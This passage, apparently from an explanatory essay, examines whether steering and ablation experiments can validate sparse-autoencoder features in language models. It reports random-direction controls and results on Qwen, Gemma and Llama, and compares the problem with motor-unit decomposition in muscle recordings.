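An effect does not show that the direction is a separate unit, though. For a small push, the change in output is approximately g·(c·d), where the vector g gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation vector. Suppose that A and B are two distinct sources with perpendicular directions, and that a push of length 1 along either raises the output by 1. The table compares four candidates for a feature:

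| Direction of the push | Effect if the output depends on A and B | Effect if it depends only on A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B alone | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equal blend of A and B | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |

When the output depends on both sources, the blend has a larger effect than either source alone. Choosing features by the size of their effect would therefore favour a blend over the true features. Comparing with random directions would not correct this, because the blend's effect is nearly 50 times that of a random direction.

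Steering experiments are consistent with this. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary need a smaller push to produce a given effect, because the push also moves the activation vector along the neighbouring directions. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour, their effects add up.

Ablation has a similar limit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine chosen features reduced accuracy on a task from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average. The chosen features therefore carried information that the task needed. The paper points out that this does not make each one necessary, and a different set of directions covering the same region could have had the same effect.

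Researchers can test whether a feature's effect is specific as well as large. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides a feature's effect on its intended target by its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means that removing the feature causes general damage. This works well in a small artificial network, where the experimenter knows every target. For a language model, researchers must choose which other behaviours to check, and a merged feature looks specific if they check only one of its two parts.

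Whether a feature affects the output may also depend less on its direction than on when it is active. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted 328 features with a measurable effect on the output, and still counted 225 after replacing all the learned directions with random ones.

### A control with random directions

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compared steering along features with equally strong steering along random directions. They chose three features of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. Judging by the texts that activated them most, these features seemed to represent philosophy of mind, statements such as "as an AI", and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. When the researchers suppressed all three together, the model kept the structure of a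 recipe but filled it with placeholder text.

The control used 50 random directions, with the strength set so that the activation vectors changed in length and angle by about the same amount as with the features. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions with the three features (9.7 per cent) and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions (0.25 per cent). In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, feature directions also damaged performance on unrelated tasks more than matched random directions did. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change and not just on its strength. The random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third, so comparing them only with unaltered text would have shown an effect too.

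Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the three features as individually replaceable but jointly necessary. This does not establish that there are three units. Steering them together changes the activation vector to

x + c(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

which is a single push along the sum of the three directions. If another dictionary had one feature pointing along that sum, steering it would have given exactly the same text. If it had ten features with the same sum, so would steering all ten.

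They also found that a feature's effect can change with the strength of the steering. When asked about itself, Qwen normally gave a disclaimer that it was an AI. Moderate steering along the disclaimer feature made it answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore not predict what steering will do, and one steering experiment is not enough to correct the label.

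### Different tools in the two fields

The two fields are strong in almost opposite places:

| Check | Motor units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Definition independent of the algorithm | A motor neuron and its muscle fibres | No agreed definition |
| Second instrument | Electrodes inside the muscle, for the units they reach | None |
| Completeness of the recording | Noisy, with many units missing | Every activation, exactly |
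| Altering a single candidate | Difficult, because stimulating a nerve usually activates many units | Easy for any direction at any strength |
| Simulated ground truth | Anatomy and physics constrain the simulation | The experimenter has to guess what features are like |

Two-source validation works because a motor neuron's discharges reach the two sets of electrodes through different tissue. Network researchers have no comparable second route, but they also have no missing data to recover, because they already have the complete activation vector. Reading it again returns the same numbers. They can read every later layer, but each layer transforms and mixes what it receives, so deciding which parts of a later layer correspond to one feature raises the same question.

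Tests with known answers provide some of the missing evidence. The first-letter test for absorption checks whether an SAE has isolated a concept that researchers chose in advance. This can expose a bad feature, much as a needle recording can expose a bad spike train. But researchers chose to count first letters as one item, and the network may not represent them that way. Networks built with known weights provide a stronger test, because their designers know which directions the computation uses. Like simulated muscles, they can show that a method works in principle, but not that a language model is organised in the same way.

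Interventions would be more decisive if researchers first agreed on what a unit is. They could define it as a direction that a later part of the network responds to separately from others. For example, if a neuron switches on only when the activation along one direction passes a threshold, that direction would count as a unit, and an experimenter could find it by varying the intervention. But each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, which respond to many overlapping directions, so this definition could produce far more units than an SAE has features.
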